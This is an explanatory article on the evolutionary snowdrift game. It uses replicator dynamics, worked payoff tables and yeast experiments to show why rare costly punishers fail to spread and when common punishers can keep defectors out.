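# Costly punishment in the snowdrift game: why rare punishers fail to spread, and how rewards compare

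## What are the snowdrift game and costly punishment?

The snowdrift game is a mathematical model of two people who both gain from a piece of work that either could do alone. Each would prefer to leave the work to the other, but would rather do it alone than see it go undone. Biologists and social scientists use the game to study how cooperation persists among individuals who pursue their own gain. It is also called chicken in economics and political science, and the hawk-dove game in behavioural ecology. One remedy theorists have tried in this game and related ones is costly punishment, in which a player gives up some of their own earnings to reduce the earnings of someone who did not help.

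The snowdrift game is named after a story in which a blizzard traps two drivers on either side of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the car. In Hauert's *Cooperation in structured populations* (2004), an interactive tutorial, getting home is worth b to each driver and clearing the drift costs c in labour, with b larger than c. If both shovel, they split the labour and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, both get home, but the shoveller does all the work and gets b − c, while the other driver gets b. If neither shovels, both stay stuck and get 0. A driver who shovels is a cooperator (C), and a driver who stays in the car is a defector (D).

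A driver's best reply is always the opposite of what the other driver does. If the other driver shovels, staying in the car earns b, while shovelling earns b − c/2. If the other driver stays in the car, shovelling earns b − c, which is more than the 0 from staying put.

The two parameters, b and c, can be reduced to one. A strategy spreads or shrinks depending on how its payoff compares with those of other strategies, so dividing every payoff by the same positive number changes only how fast this happens. Dividing by b − c/2, the payoff when both drivers shovel, leaves only the cost-to-benefit ratio r = c/(2b − c).

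| Own choice | Other driver's choice | Payoff | With b = 13, c = 6 | Rescaled | With r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel | Shovel | b − c/2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Shovel | Stay | b − c | 7 | 1 − r | 0.7 |
| Stay | Shovel | b | 13 | 1 + r | 1.3 |
| Stay | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio r is near 0 when the cost of the work is small compared with the benefit, and near 1 when the cost of doing it alone is almost as large as the benefit. It differs from c/b, which is about 0.46 in the example, while r is 0.3. Some authors use c/b instead, so their figures need converting before they can be compared with values of r.

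### Why cooperators and defectors coexist

The payoffs alone do not settle how common each behaviour becomes. For that, theorists usually turn to replicator dynamics: equations in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. Growth can stand for offspring, or for people copying whoever is doing well. The standard setting is a very large, well-mixed population, one in which anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. Write x for the share of cooperators, f_C for a cooperator's average earnings and f̄ for the average earnings of the whole population. Then

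dx/dt = x (f_C − f̄).

A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so f_C = x + (1 − x)(1 − r). A defector earns something only from cooperators, so f_D = x(1 + r). The difference f_C − f_D simplifies to 1 − r − x. The population average is a weighted mean of f_C and f_D, so the right-hand side of the equation becomes x(1 − x)(1 − r − x). This is a special case of the formula that Iyer and Killingback (2016) give in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* for any two-player, two-strategy game.

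That expression is positive when cooperators make up less than 1 − r of the population and negative when they make up more. With r = 0.3 and 90% of the population cooperating, a cooperator earns 0.97 and a defector 1.17, so defectors become more common. If only half cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.85 and a defector 0.65, so cooperators become more common. Any starting mixture therefore moves towards 70% cooperators and 30% defectors. In general, the stable mixture is 1 − r cooperators and r defectors. A population entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors would also stay as it is, but only until a player of the other kind appeared.

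This holds for a single population. *Cooperation in the two-population snowdrift game with punishment enforced through different mechanisms* (2016) covers two populations in which players meet only players from the other population. The mixture is then no longer stable, and one population can end up doing all the shovelling for the other.

In the mixture at x = 1 − r, cooperators and defectors earn the same amount, (1 − r)(1 + r) = 1 − r². With r = 0.3, each earns 0.91, whereas full cooperation would give everyone 1. Even defectors therefore earn less than they would if everyone cooperated. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, count the game as a social dilemma for this reason.

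The missing 0.09 comes entirely from meetings between two defectors, in which nobody clears the snow. When a cooperator meets a defector, the snow still gets cleared, and the pair earns (1 − r) + (1 + r) = 2, the same total as two cooperators. In the stable mixture, a share r² of all meetings is between two defectors. That is 9% at r = 0.3 and 64% at r = 0.8, where the average payoff falls to 0.36. Punishments and rewards are supposed to close this gap. When r is small, there is little to gain, and an incentive that uses up more than r² per person would leave everyone worse off than no incentive.

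### Games in which defectors take over

Most of the theory of cooperation developed around the prisoner's dilemma, a harsher game than the snowdrift game. In it, a cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a benefit b, and gets none of that benefit. With b = 13 and c = 6 as before, a player who meets a cooperator gets 13 by defecting and 7 by cooperating, while a player who meets a defector gets 0 by defecting and −6 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 6 in both cases, so it is better whatever the share of cooperators, and cooperators die out under replicator dynamics.

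The snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in whether a player's worst outcome is doing the work alone or having no one do it. According to EvoLudo, a website of tutorials on evolutionary games, the snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the cost of clearing the drift rises above b but stays below 2b, because a lone shoveller then makes a loss.

The linear public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to groups, and many of the results on punishment come from it. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) uses a version in which each of N players can contribute an amount c, which is multiplied by a factor greater than one and shared among the other N − 1 players. With five players, a contribution of 1 and a factor of 3, each player earns 2 if all contribute. If one of them stops, that player earns 3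 and the other four drop to 1.25. Players get nothing back from their own contributions, so each earns more by not contributing, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons that way, they all earn 0.

Researchers disagree about which game better describes real life. *Why humans might help strangers* objects to treating every social dilemma as a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma, because this assumes that benefits rise in proportion to contributions. The choice of game matters here because it changes what punishment has to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, punishment has to keep cooperation from dying out, whereas in a snowdrift game most players may already cooperate, and any benefit from punishers would have to come from removing a minority of defectors.

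### A case from biology

Yeast is the standard living example. Yeast cells prefer glucose and fructose, but they can live on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that breaks sucrose down into those two sugars. Making invertase uses some of the cell's resources. The breakdown happens near the cell wall, and the cell that made the enzyme captures only about 1% of the resulting sugar, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*. The rest drifts away and is available to any cell nearby.

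Jeff Gore and colleagues at MIT created a strain that makes no invertase and grew it with the strain that does. In most of their experiments the two strains persisted together at an equilibrium, and MIT News' *The games microbes play* quotes Gore as saying that the starting proportions did not matter. This is a snowdrift game because a producer keeps 1% of the sugar, which is enough to make it better off producing the enzyme when it is among non-producers. If all the sugar drifted away, producers would die out, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

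Yeast match the snowdrift game only in part. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, confirmed that making invertase is costly: where there was no sucrose to break down, non-producers had a fitness advantage of about 4%. They also confirmed that it helps the group, since on sucrose a pure culture of producers grew about 20% faster than a pure culture of non-producers. But the cultures that reached the largest final size contained both strains, whereas in the snowdrift game the group does best when everyone cooperates. The difference arises partly because yeast cells use sugar wastefully when it is plentiful. The yeast experiments therefore support the game's prediction of a stable mixture, but not its prediction that the group does worse with a mixture than with full cooperation.

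It is also doubtful that the mixture exists outside the laboratory. MacLean and colleagues put non-producers at roughly 10% of yeast strains. In *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, however, Bozdag and Greig (2014) examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all of them produced invertase.

### Punishers, rewarders and second-order free riders

A fine that wiped out the defector's advantage would remove the reason to defect. But somebody has to impose it, which takes time and effort and may provoke retaliation. Models represent this with a third kind of player, the punisher (P), who cooperates and also pays a punishment cost, α, to impose a fine, β, on each defector they meet. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2011) added such a player to the two drivers' game in *Costly punishment and cooperation in the evolutionary snowdrift game*. Group models still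 use much the same definition. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), a punisher contributes to the pool and fines every defector in the group, and the fine is larger than its cost to the punisher.

If fines deter defectors, everybody gains, including cooperators who never punish. A cooperator who shovels but leaves the cost of punishing to others is a second-order free rider, and earns more than a punisher whenever there are defectors to fine. Punishers could fine second-order free riders too, but Sigmund and colleagues note that this invites a third order of free riders, who punish defectors but not the players who fail to punish, and so on without end.

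How bad the problem is depends on when punishers pay. Peer punishers pay to fine defectors themselves after the game. Pool punishers pay beforehand into a fund that then fines defectors, which Sigmund and colleagues compare to paying for a police force instead of taking the law into one's own hands. In a group without defectors, peer punishers have no one to fine, so they earn the same as plain cooperators. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) points out that pool punishers always earn less than cooperators because they pay every time. However, the fund's list of contributors shows who did not pay even when nobody defects, whereas peer punishers then look the same as second-order free riders.

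Rewards come in the same two forms. A rewarder (R) cooperates and also pays to benefit those who cooperate, either directly or through a pool. *Evolution of cooperation and costly incentives in the continuous snowdrift game* (Sasaki, 2016) describes a pool reward in which players pay into a fund and only those who contributed to the joint work share the proceeds. The proceeds must exceed the payments for the fund to be worthwhile. Second-order free riders receive a share without paying into the fund, because they contributed to the joint work.

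### Starting from small numbers

Every new behaviour starts out rare, so theorists first test whether a strategy can invade when rare, that is, grow from a very small share of a population that plays other strategies. In a well-mixed population, a rare type almost never meets its own kind, so only its payoff against the residents matters. Cooperators can invade in the snowdrift game because a lone cooperator among defectors earns 1 − r, while the defectors earn 0 from one another. A lone defector among cooperators earns 1 + r, more than the 1 that cooperators earn from one another, so defectors can invade too. The two types end up coexisting because each can invade the other.

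A rare punisher enters a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors who each earn 1 − r², and to spread it must earn more than that after paying for fines. Sasaki, a mathematician then at the University of Vienna, discussed earlier models with fixed strategies near the end of the 2016 paper, which is otherwise about rewards. Sasaki wrote that these models had shown that costly punishment is "not likely to emerge when rare, without any supportive mechanism" in games where cooperators and defectors can coexist.

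Two papers support that claim, the one by Xu and colleagues and a follow-up by Chan, Xu and colleagues (2013), *Evolutionary snowdrift game incorporating costly punishment in structured populations*, which places the players on a square lattice. Three people worked on both papers, so the results don't come from independent groups. The claim covers only whether punishers can increase from small numbers, not what happens when they are already common. Cooperators and defectors can coexist without any support.

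A supportive mechanism is any added feature that helps a costly strategy become established, such as repeated meetings or a spatial structure in which people deal only with their neighbours. Researchers were still looking for such features ten years later. In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, Sasaki and Uchida (2026) combined punishment with reciprocity and found that sufficiently efficient punishment could then raise collective welfare above its level without punishment, with some defectors still present.

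## Why do punishers fail to spread when they are rare?

The payoffs in Xu and colleagues' model, which adds punishers to the two drivers' game, explain why rare punishers fail to spread. *Cooperation in the two-population snowdrift game with punishment enforced through different mechanisms*, by André Barreira da Silva Rocha, lists them in full, scaled so that two drivers who both shovel get 1 each. Each row below gives what a player of that type earns from one meeting.

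| Own strategy | Meets a cooperator | Meets a defector | Meets a punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator (C) | 1 | 1 − r | 1 |
| Defector (D) | 1 + r | 0 | 1 + r − β |
| Punisher (P) | 1 | 1 − r − α | 1 |

Rocha considers only fines that hurt the defector more than they cost the punisher, so β is larger than α.

The rows for cooperators and punishers differ only in the cell for defectors, where the punisher earns α less. Cooperating therefore weakly dominates punishing, meaning that it never earns less and sometimes earns more.

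Now let x, y and z be the shares of cooperators, defectors and punishers in a well-mixed population. A cooperator gets 1 from everyone except defectors, and loses r whenever the other driver is a defector. A punisher loses r + α in the same meetings. A defector gets 1 + r from everyone who shovels, a share 1 − y of the population, and pays β at each meeting with a punisher. The average earnings are therefore

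f_C = 1 − ry

f_P = 1 − (r + α)y

f_D = (1 + r)(1 − y) − βz

and a punisher's earnings differ from a cooperator's by

f_P − f_C = −αy.

As long as there are any defectors, a punisher does worse than a cooperator.

### A few punishers in the stable mixture

Suppose cooperators and defectors have settled at their stable mixture, where y = r and everyone earns 1 − r². A few punishers then appear, too few to change what anyone else earns. Each punisher earns 1 − (r + α)r, which is αr below the population average. Under replicator dynamics, their share therefore shrinks at rate αr.

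With r = 0.3, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the residents earn 0.91 and a punisher earns 0.88. The punishers' growth rate is therefore −0.03, and their share halves about every 23 units of time. The balance between cooperators and defectors recovers from a disturbance seven times as fast, at rate r(1 − r) = 0.21. Xu and colleagues used the same cost and fine in their simulations. Rocha reports that punishers disappeared from those simulations whenever r was above roughly 0.20, and cooperators and defectors returned to shares of 1 − r and r.

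The rate αr also grows with r, because there are more defectors to fine. At r = 0.8, punishers would decline at a rate of 0.08 instead of 0.03. The stable mixture also wastes the most when r is high, so rare punishers decline fastest in the games where removing defectors would help most.

The fine β does not appear in αr, so a harsher fine does not make up for the cost of imposing it. A fine lowers the earnings of defectors but adds nothing to the punisher's own. If punishers make up 1% of the population, a fine of 0.5 lowers the average defector's earnings by only 0.005 per meeting. Once punishers are numerous enough for fines to matter, defectors become scarcer. Setting f_C equal to f_D shows that cooperators and defectors then balance at y = r − βz. But cooperators benefit from this scarcity as much as punishers do, without bearing the cost of punishing.

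Here are the earnings for the same r, α and β, with the balance between cooperators and defectors adjusted to the number of punishers:

| Punishers | Defectors | A cooperator or defector earns | A punisher earns | Population average | Growth rate of punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 30% | 0.910 | 0.880 | 0.910 | −0.030 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.923 | −0.023 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.951 | −0.011 |

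At 30% punishers, everyone, including the punishers, earns more than the 0.91 they would earn without punishment. Punishers still become less common, because in replicator dynamics a strategy spreads only if it earns more than the population average. A harsher fine would reduce the share of defectors sooner and slow the punishers' decline. But punishers still could not spread while cooperators and defectors remained in balance, because a punisher would earn αy less than either.

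### Punishers against defectors alone

The picture changes completely if plain cooperators are absent. With only punishers and defectors in the population, the difference in earnings is

f_P − f_D = (1 − r − α)(1 − z) + (β − r)z.

The first term matters most when punishers are rare. A lone punisher among defectors gets the road cleared but does all the work and pays α to fine its opponent, earning 1 − r − α. Defectors get 0 from one another, so punishers can invade whenever α is below 1 − r. When punishers are common, the second term matters most. A defector who meets a punisher gains r by staying in the car and loses β to the fine, so a fine larger than r makes defection unprofitable. If both conditions hold, punishers earn more than defectors in any mixture of the two and replace them entirely.

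With the same game, cost and fine as before, a lone punisher among defectors earns 0.6, while the defectors earn 0. Its share grows at a rate of 0.6, compared with a decline of 0.03 in the mixture with cooperators.

Rocha names the four possible combinations of cost and fine, for a model in which cooperators themselves do the punishing. Rocha's model has two populations, but the payoffs also determine what happens in a single population of punishers and defectors:

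| Rocha's name | Cost | Fine | Outcome in a single population | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | α < 1 − r | β > r | Punishers replace defectors | r = 0.3, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 |
| Soft | α < 1 − r | β < r | The two coexist | r = 0.3, α = 0.1, β = 0.2: 86% punishers |
| Harsh | α > 1 − r | β > r | Punishers win only if they start out common enough | r = 0.3, α = 0.8, β = 0.9: at least 14% needed |
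| Inefficient | α > 1 − r | β < r | Defectors replace punishers | r = 0.8, α = 0.3, β = 0.5 |

In the efficient and soft cases, punishers spread readily even when they are rare. In the full game, they are stopped by second-order free riders, who cooperate but do not punish. Defectors matter only because fining them lowers the punishers' own payoffs.

This is specific to games like the snowdrift game. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, analysed punishment in a linear public goods game, where a lone punisher would earn less than the defectors even if punishing were free. One of their examples has groups of five, a contribution of 1 and a multiplication factor of 3. In their version all five members share the proceeds, including the contributor, who gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4. Fining the four defectors costs a lone punisher another 0.03 each,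 which brings its loss to 0.52, while the defectors around it earn roughly 0.

Their payoffs imply that, with a fine of 0.5, punishers earn more than defectors only once they make up about a quarter of a population of the two. Rare punishers in a public goods game therefore have to overcome defectors first and then second-order free riders. In a snowdrift game, when punishing lowers the punisher's payoff only slightly, they only have to overcome the second-order free riders.

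A remedy for the snowdrift game would therefore have to give punishers some advantage over other contributors. Helping contributors survive among defectors would solve half of the problem in a public goods game, but in a snowdrift game contributors survive without help.

### Why the three types cannot coexist for long

No steady mixture of cooperators, defectors and punishers exists. Their shares could stay constant only if all three types earned the same. But cooperators and punishers earn the same only when αy = 0, which, with a positive cost, means there are no defectors.

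That leaves the possibility of endless cycles, in which punishers decline for a while and then recover. The ratio of punishers to cooperators rules this out too. Under replicator dynamics the logarithm of the ratio changes at a rate equal to the difference in earnings:

d/dt ln(z/x) = f_P − f_C = −αy.

The right-hand side is negative whenever there are defectors, so the ratio can only fall. This rules out a cycle, which would have to return the ratio to its starting value. If defectors persist, the ratio keeps falling towards zero and punishers vanish. If defectors die out quickly enough, punishers have nobody left to fine, the ratio stops falling, and some mixture of cooperators and punishers remains. Xu and colleagues found only these two outcomes in their simulations. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperative behavior in N-person evolutionary snowdrift games with punishment*, extended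 the model to larger groups and found that the three strategies could not coexist in those either.

Punishing is weakly dominated because it earns less than the strategy that dominates it only against some opponents, in this case defectors. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) explains the more general rule that a weakly dominated strategy dies out under replicator dynamics if those opponents remain above some minimum share, but may survive if they disappear.

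However, whether punishers survive in the second outcome depends on how people learn. The replicator equation assumes that they respond to what a strategy earns now. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* also covers learners who respond to a strategy's accumulated record. Among these learners, weakly dominated strategies always die out, provided that nobody starts with a bias towards any strategy. Intuitively, people keep moving away from a strategy with a bad record even after the circumstances that produced the record have gone. These learners would therefore give up punishing even after defectors had disappeared from the population.

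Suppose equally tiny numbers of cooperators and punishers enter a population made up almost entirely of defectors, with r, α and β as before. Both types spread at first, cooperators at a rate of 0.7 and punishers at 0.6. But to keep defectors out for good, punishers would have to exceed a share of r/β, here 60%, and so outnumber cooperators by more than three to two. Because the ratio of punishers to cooperators starts at one to one and never rises, the population must end up with only cooperators and defectors. Being able to invade a population of defectors therefore helps punishers little if cooperators can invade it too.

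### Is it impossible or only unlikely?

In an infinitely large population without chance events, a rare punisher who enters the stable mixture can't spread for any α above zero, however small. Sasaki's statement that costly punishment is "not likely" to emerge when rare is therefore weaker than the calculation supports. "Not likely" makes sense only for finite populations, where a strategy that earns less than its rivals can still become more common by chance.

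Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, show how to put a number on this luck. In one of the processes they describe, a player compares earnings with a randomly chosen other player and may copy that player's strategy. A parameter w, the intensity of selection, determines how much the difference in earnings affects the decision. When w is 0, earnings make no difference, and a single newcomer in a population of N has a chance of 1/N of eventually replacing everyone else. If the newcomer always earns d less than the residents, the chance falls to

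(e^(wd) − 1) / (e^(wdN) − 1).

For a rough estimate, suppose that one of 100 players who shovel is a punisher and that defectors stay at 30% of the population. The punisher's disadvantage is then αr. If punishing were free, the punisher's chance of replacing all the cooperators would be 1%. With w = 1, the chance is about 0.16% when α = 0.1 and 0.86% when α = 0.01. These last two figures are somewhat too low, because punishers reduce the share of defectors as they spread and then have fewer to punish. With 1,000 players and α = 0.1, the chance is negligible even after correcting for this. Traulsen and Hauert conclude more generally that when N multiplied by w is large, a rare strategy with a disadvantage practically never takes over, as the replicator equation predicts.

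Mutation can also help punishers when punishing costs little. Mutation here means any change of strategy unrelated to earnings, such as a person trying out punishment on a whim. If one player in 10,000 takes up punishing this way per unit of time, the newcomers replace those who give it up, and punishers persist at about 0.3% of the population when α = 0.1 and at between 3% and 4% when α = 0.01. They still do not spread by their own success, and they would disappear without the newcomers.

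Cooperation can also look stable for a while in a finite population. In simulations of a public goods game, *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* found that a population could temporarily have few or no defectors. Cooperators and punishers then coexisted because neither had an advantage, but their numbers drifted at random and defectors eventually returned.

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, warn against dismissing such effects. Modellers who use the replicator equation can safely leave out dominated strategies, they write, but when selection is weak these strategies can strongly affect which behaviours are common and how a population moves from one state to another. They also warn that the choice of strategies can bias a model towards cooperation. In the model with cooperators, defectors and punishers, two of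 the three types shovel, so random mutation alone would produce a population in which two thirds shovel. A simulation with frequent mutation and weak selection could therefore show plenty of cooperation even if punishment contributed nothing. For any finite-population result, it makes sense to ask whether punishers did better than they would have if earnings had no effect on which strategies spread.

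### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends on the formula f_P − f_C = −αy, which holds only if the cost of fining is the only difference between punishers and cooperators. This requires that both types meet defectors equally often and that everyone they meet treats them alike, which several features of the model ensure.

Meetings are one-shot, and the two players never knowingly meet again, so a punisher who pays α cannot recover the cost from the same partner later. A fined defector still stays in the car at the next meeting, and defection becomes rarer only because others stop copying it. Real punishment often takes place under other conditions. *When Punishment Pays* gives several animal examples, including superb fairy-wrens, which punish subordinates for failing to help, and client fish, which chase cleaner fish for eating their tissue instead of their parasites. In cases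 like these, the offender may behave better next time, and the punisher may be the one who benefits.

Punishers need a benefit that cooperators who don't punish do not get. If fined defectors began to shovel with everyone, those cooperators would gain as much as punishers without bearing the cost of punishing.

Nobody has a reputation in the model, so a defector cannot tell a punisher from a cooperator until it is fined. The result would reverse if defectors could recognise punishers and shovelled often enough to avoid the fine. A lone punisher would break even with cooperators if defectors shovelled in a share α/(r + α) of their meetings with it, which is a quarter in the worked example, and would do better than cooperators above that share.

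Players meet at random, so punishers and cooperators face the same share of defectors. If they interact mostly with neighbours, one type may end up surrounded by defectors while the other does not. In a public goods game on a grid, *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* found that defectors eliminated the cooperators who did not punish and left punishing cooperators in the majority.

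The model also lets only cooperators punish and only defectors be fined. García and Traulsen object to this restriction in public goods models, because people in experiments sometimes punish those who contribute. Adding defectors who fine cooperators would not let rare punishers spread in the snowdrift game. If these defectors fined punishers too, they would take the same amount from both types of contributor and leave the gap of αy unchanged. If they fined only cooperators who do not punish, they would narrow the gap, but they would earn less than ordinary defectors whenever they fined someone, so they would have the same difficulty spreading as punishers do.

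## Can punishers keep defectors out once they are common?

The handicap that keeps rare punishers from spreading disappears when there are no defectors, because there is nobody to fine. Whether punishers can then stop defectors from coming back depends on how common the punishers are.

Take a population that contains only cooperators and punishers, with punishers at a share z. Everyone shovels and everyone earns 1. Now one player starts staying in the car. This defector gets 1 + r at every meeting, because every other driver shovels, and loses β whenever the other driver is a punisher, which happens with probability z. Its average earnings are therefore 1 + r − βz. That is less than the 1 everyone else earns if

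z > r/β.

With r = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the threshold is 60%. If punishers make up 70% of the population, a defector earns 0.95 and defection dies out. At 50%, a defector earns 1.05 and others start copying it. If the fine is smaller than r, the threshold is above 100%, so even a population of only punishers cannot keep defectors out. With β = 0.2, for example, a defector among punishers earns 1.1. Xu and colleagues derived the same threshold for their two-driver model.

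The size of the fine strongly affects whether common punishers can keep defectors out, although it has no effect on whether rare punishers can spread. Raising β from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the threshold from 60% to 20%. The punishment cost α does not affect the threshold, because in a large population each punisher almost never meets the one defector.

### How the starting shares decide the outcome

The threshold applies to a population that has already lost its defectors. A population that starts with all three types loses either its defectors or its punishers. Xu and colleagues found that, for a given game, cost and fine, the starting shares of the three types could determine which type disappeared.

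It helps to count punishers and defectors per cooperator, u = z/x and v = y/x. As before, the logarithm of u falls at a rate of αy. For v, the equation is

d/dt ln v = f_D − f_C = r − y − βz.

The number of defectors per cooperator falls too, as long as y + βz is larger than r. Defectors therefore have to die out before punishers become too scarce to keep them out. In the worked example, with α = 0.1, punishers must still outnumber cooperators by more than three to two when the last defectors disappear.

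Dividing the rate of change of v by that of u removes time from the problem and leaves a linear equation. Its exact solution, provided α differs from 1 − r, is

v = r/(1 − r) − u(β − r)/(1 − r − α) + K u^((1 − r)/α).

With the example's numbers, the equation becomes v = 0.429 − 0.333u + K u⁷, where the starting shares determine the constant K. The population moves along this curve as u falls. If v reaches zero while u is above 1.5, defectors are gone and the shares stop changing. Otherwise u keeps falling towards zero and v ends at 0.429, which is the familiar mix of 70% cooperators and 30% defectors.

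A small difference at the start can be enough to change the result. From 65% punishers, 25% cooperators and 10% defectors, the population ends with about 69% punishers and 31% cooperators. From 60%, 30% and 10%, defectors fall to about 0.2% of the population, but by then punishers have slipped just below the threshold. Defectors recover and punishers vanish. (In a population of 1,000, that low point is two defectors, so chance could easily have finished them off.)

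The table gives the share of punishers that the population needs among those who shovel, for different starting numbers of defectors.

| Defectors at the start | Punishers needed among those who shovel |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 60% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 79% |

The requirement rises slowly. A population that starts with 90% defectors, 8% punishers and 2% cooperators still loses its defectors and ends with about 64% punishers. Punishers' success depends less on their share of the whole population than on whether they outnumber the cooperators who don't punish.

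In the solution, when α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and all three types start with equal shares, the end state switches at r ≈ 0.196. This matches the switch at roughly 0.20 in Xu and colleagues' simulations, provided those runs also started with equal shares.

### Why full cooperation does not last

Once punishers have driven out the defectors, selection does not hold the number of punishers steady, because cooperators and punishers both earn exactly 1. Sasaki and Uchida describe the same situation in the linear public goods game, where the states without defectors form a line. Defectors can invade along only part of this line, and a population can move into that part from the rest of the line in two ways.

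One way is chance. In a finite population, players who copy one another without any difference in earnings to guide them will still make one type more common for a while and then the other. This random drift has no tendency up or down, so the probability that punishers fall to the threshold before they take over completely is

(1 − z)/(1 − r/β).

In the example, that chance is 75% if punishers start at 70% and 25% if they start at 90%. Even a complete takeover by punishers is only temporary if players occasionally stop punishing for reasons unrelated to earnings. But drift is slow in large populations. With ten times as many players, each act of copying changes the shares by a tenth as much, so drifting the same distance takes about a hundred times as many acts.

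The other way works in populations of any size, because it depends on defectors who try to invade and fail. Each attempt leaves fewer punishers per cooperator than there were before. If defectors enter at a small share ε, they decline at a rate of about βz − r, and by the time they have gone they have lowered the logarithm of the ratio by roughly

αε/(βz − r).

An incursion of 1% defectors lowers the punishers' share of the population by 0.16 percentage points when that share is 80%. At 65%, the drop is 0.9 points, because defectors take longer to die out near the threshold. About fifty such incursions would bring punishers down from 80% to the point where the next one succeeds. With α = 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would take around ten times as many. The cost of punishing therefore doesn't change the threshold, but it greatly affects how long the population stays above it.

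Players who sometimes take up punishing at random can slow this erosion, and drift in punishers' favour could also slow it. But repelling defectors never increases the number of punishers relative to cooperators.

Once defectors invade, the outcome depends on the game. In Sasaki and Uchida's public goods game, they take over the whole population. In the snowdrift game, the population returns to 70% cooperators and 30% defectors, and average earnings fall from 1 to 0.91. This decline is mild, but selection does not reverse it because the remaining punishers are too few to spread.

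### Larger groups

*Cooperative behavior in a model of evolutionary snowdrift games with N-person interactions* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2007) extends the snowdrift game from two players to groups of N, such as a small community building a bridge or students cleaning a common room. If at least one member does the work, everyone gets a benefit b. The n members who cooperate split the cost c, so each earns b − c/n. If nobody cooperates, everyone earns 0.

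Without punishers, cooperators and defectors again settle into a stable mixture, but cooperation is rarer in larger groups because each member can hope that someone else will do the work. Zheng and colleagues found that the share of cooperators falls roughly in proportion to 1/N when N is large. Rescaled as before, the earlier example of b = 13 and c = 6 becomes b = 1.3 and c = 0.6. With these values, their equation gives a cooperator share of 70% for pairs, 28% for groups of five and 14% for groups of ten. In groups of five, everyone earns about 0.96 in the stable mixture, compared with 1.18 under full cooperation. This gap of 0.22 is larger than the 0.09 in pairs, so punishment has more lost payoff to recover.

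Now add punishers, and suppose that each of them fines every defector in the group and pays α each time. In any given group, a punisher does the same work as a cooperator would in its place and receives the same benefit. The only difference is the cost of fining the defectors among the other N − 1 members:

f_P − f_C = −α(N − 1)y.

This is the two-player formula multiplied by N − 1, so again punishers cannot invade the stable mixture when rare, and the three types cannot coexist indefinitely. Larger groups make it harder for punishers to get started. With α = 0.1 and groups of five, a lone punisher in the stable mixture has nearly three defectors to fine in each game and earns about 0.67, while the others earn 0.96.

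Once punishers are common, larger groups help them. In a population without defectors, everyone does an equal part of the work and earns b − c/N. A lone defector saves its part, c/N. If fines add up, so that each punisher in the group takes β from the defector, it loses β(N − 1)z on average. Defectors stay out when

z > c/(N(N − 1)β).

For pairs, the threshold is c/(2β), or r/β, since c = 2r on the rescaled payoffs. It falls quickly as N grows, because each member has less work to avoid and faces more potential punishers.

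| Group size | Cooperators in the stable mixture without punishers | Smallest fine that can keep defectors out | Punishers needed when β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 0.30 | 60% |
| 5 | 28% | 0.03 | 6% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.007 | 1.3% |

The smallest fine in the table is just large enough to keep defectors out if everyone punishes. These figures assume that the benefit, the total cost and the fine are the same for every group size, which won't be true of every task. They also allow very heavy punishment, with four punishers taking 2 from a defector who saved 0.12. If a defector were fined 0.5 only once, however many punishers were in the group, the threshold for groups of five would hardly change, at 6.6%. It would be 24% if the total fine were 0.5 multiplied by the punishers' share of the other four members. The threshold falls under all three rules, but how far it falls depends on whether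 fines add up.

The 2015 group model by Xu and colleagues gave a similar result. Large groups, a low cost-to-benefit ratio and severe fines favoured a mixture of cooperators and punishers over one of cooperators and defectors. The final proportion of cooperators to punishers depended on the starting shares, because the shares stopped changing once defectors had gone. The mixture of cooperators and defectors had the same proportions wherever the population started.

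With α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and equal numbers of the three types at the start, punishers die out in pairs. In groups of five, defectors die out instead and punishers end at about 43% of the population, far above the 6% needed to keep defectors out. Each later incursion of defectors still lowers the punishers' share, but it would take something like 175 incursions of 1% to bring it down to that threshold, so cooperation lasts longer than in pairs. Sasaki and Uchida found much the same in the public goods game, where the range of safe mixtures widened with group size but small disturbances still eventually led to a population of defectors. The threshold there is higher, at 20% for their groups of five with a fine of 0.5, because a defector saves 0.4 instead of 0.12.

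### Tasks that one person cannot do alone

Some tasks need more than one volunteer. Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, studied groups in which at least M members must cooperate before anyone benefits, as in building a church or piling up sandbags against a flood. If fewer than M cooperate, each cooperator still spends c/M but gets no benefit.

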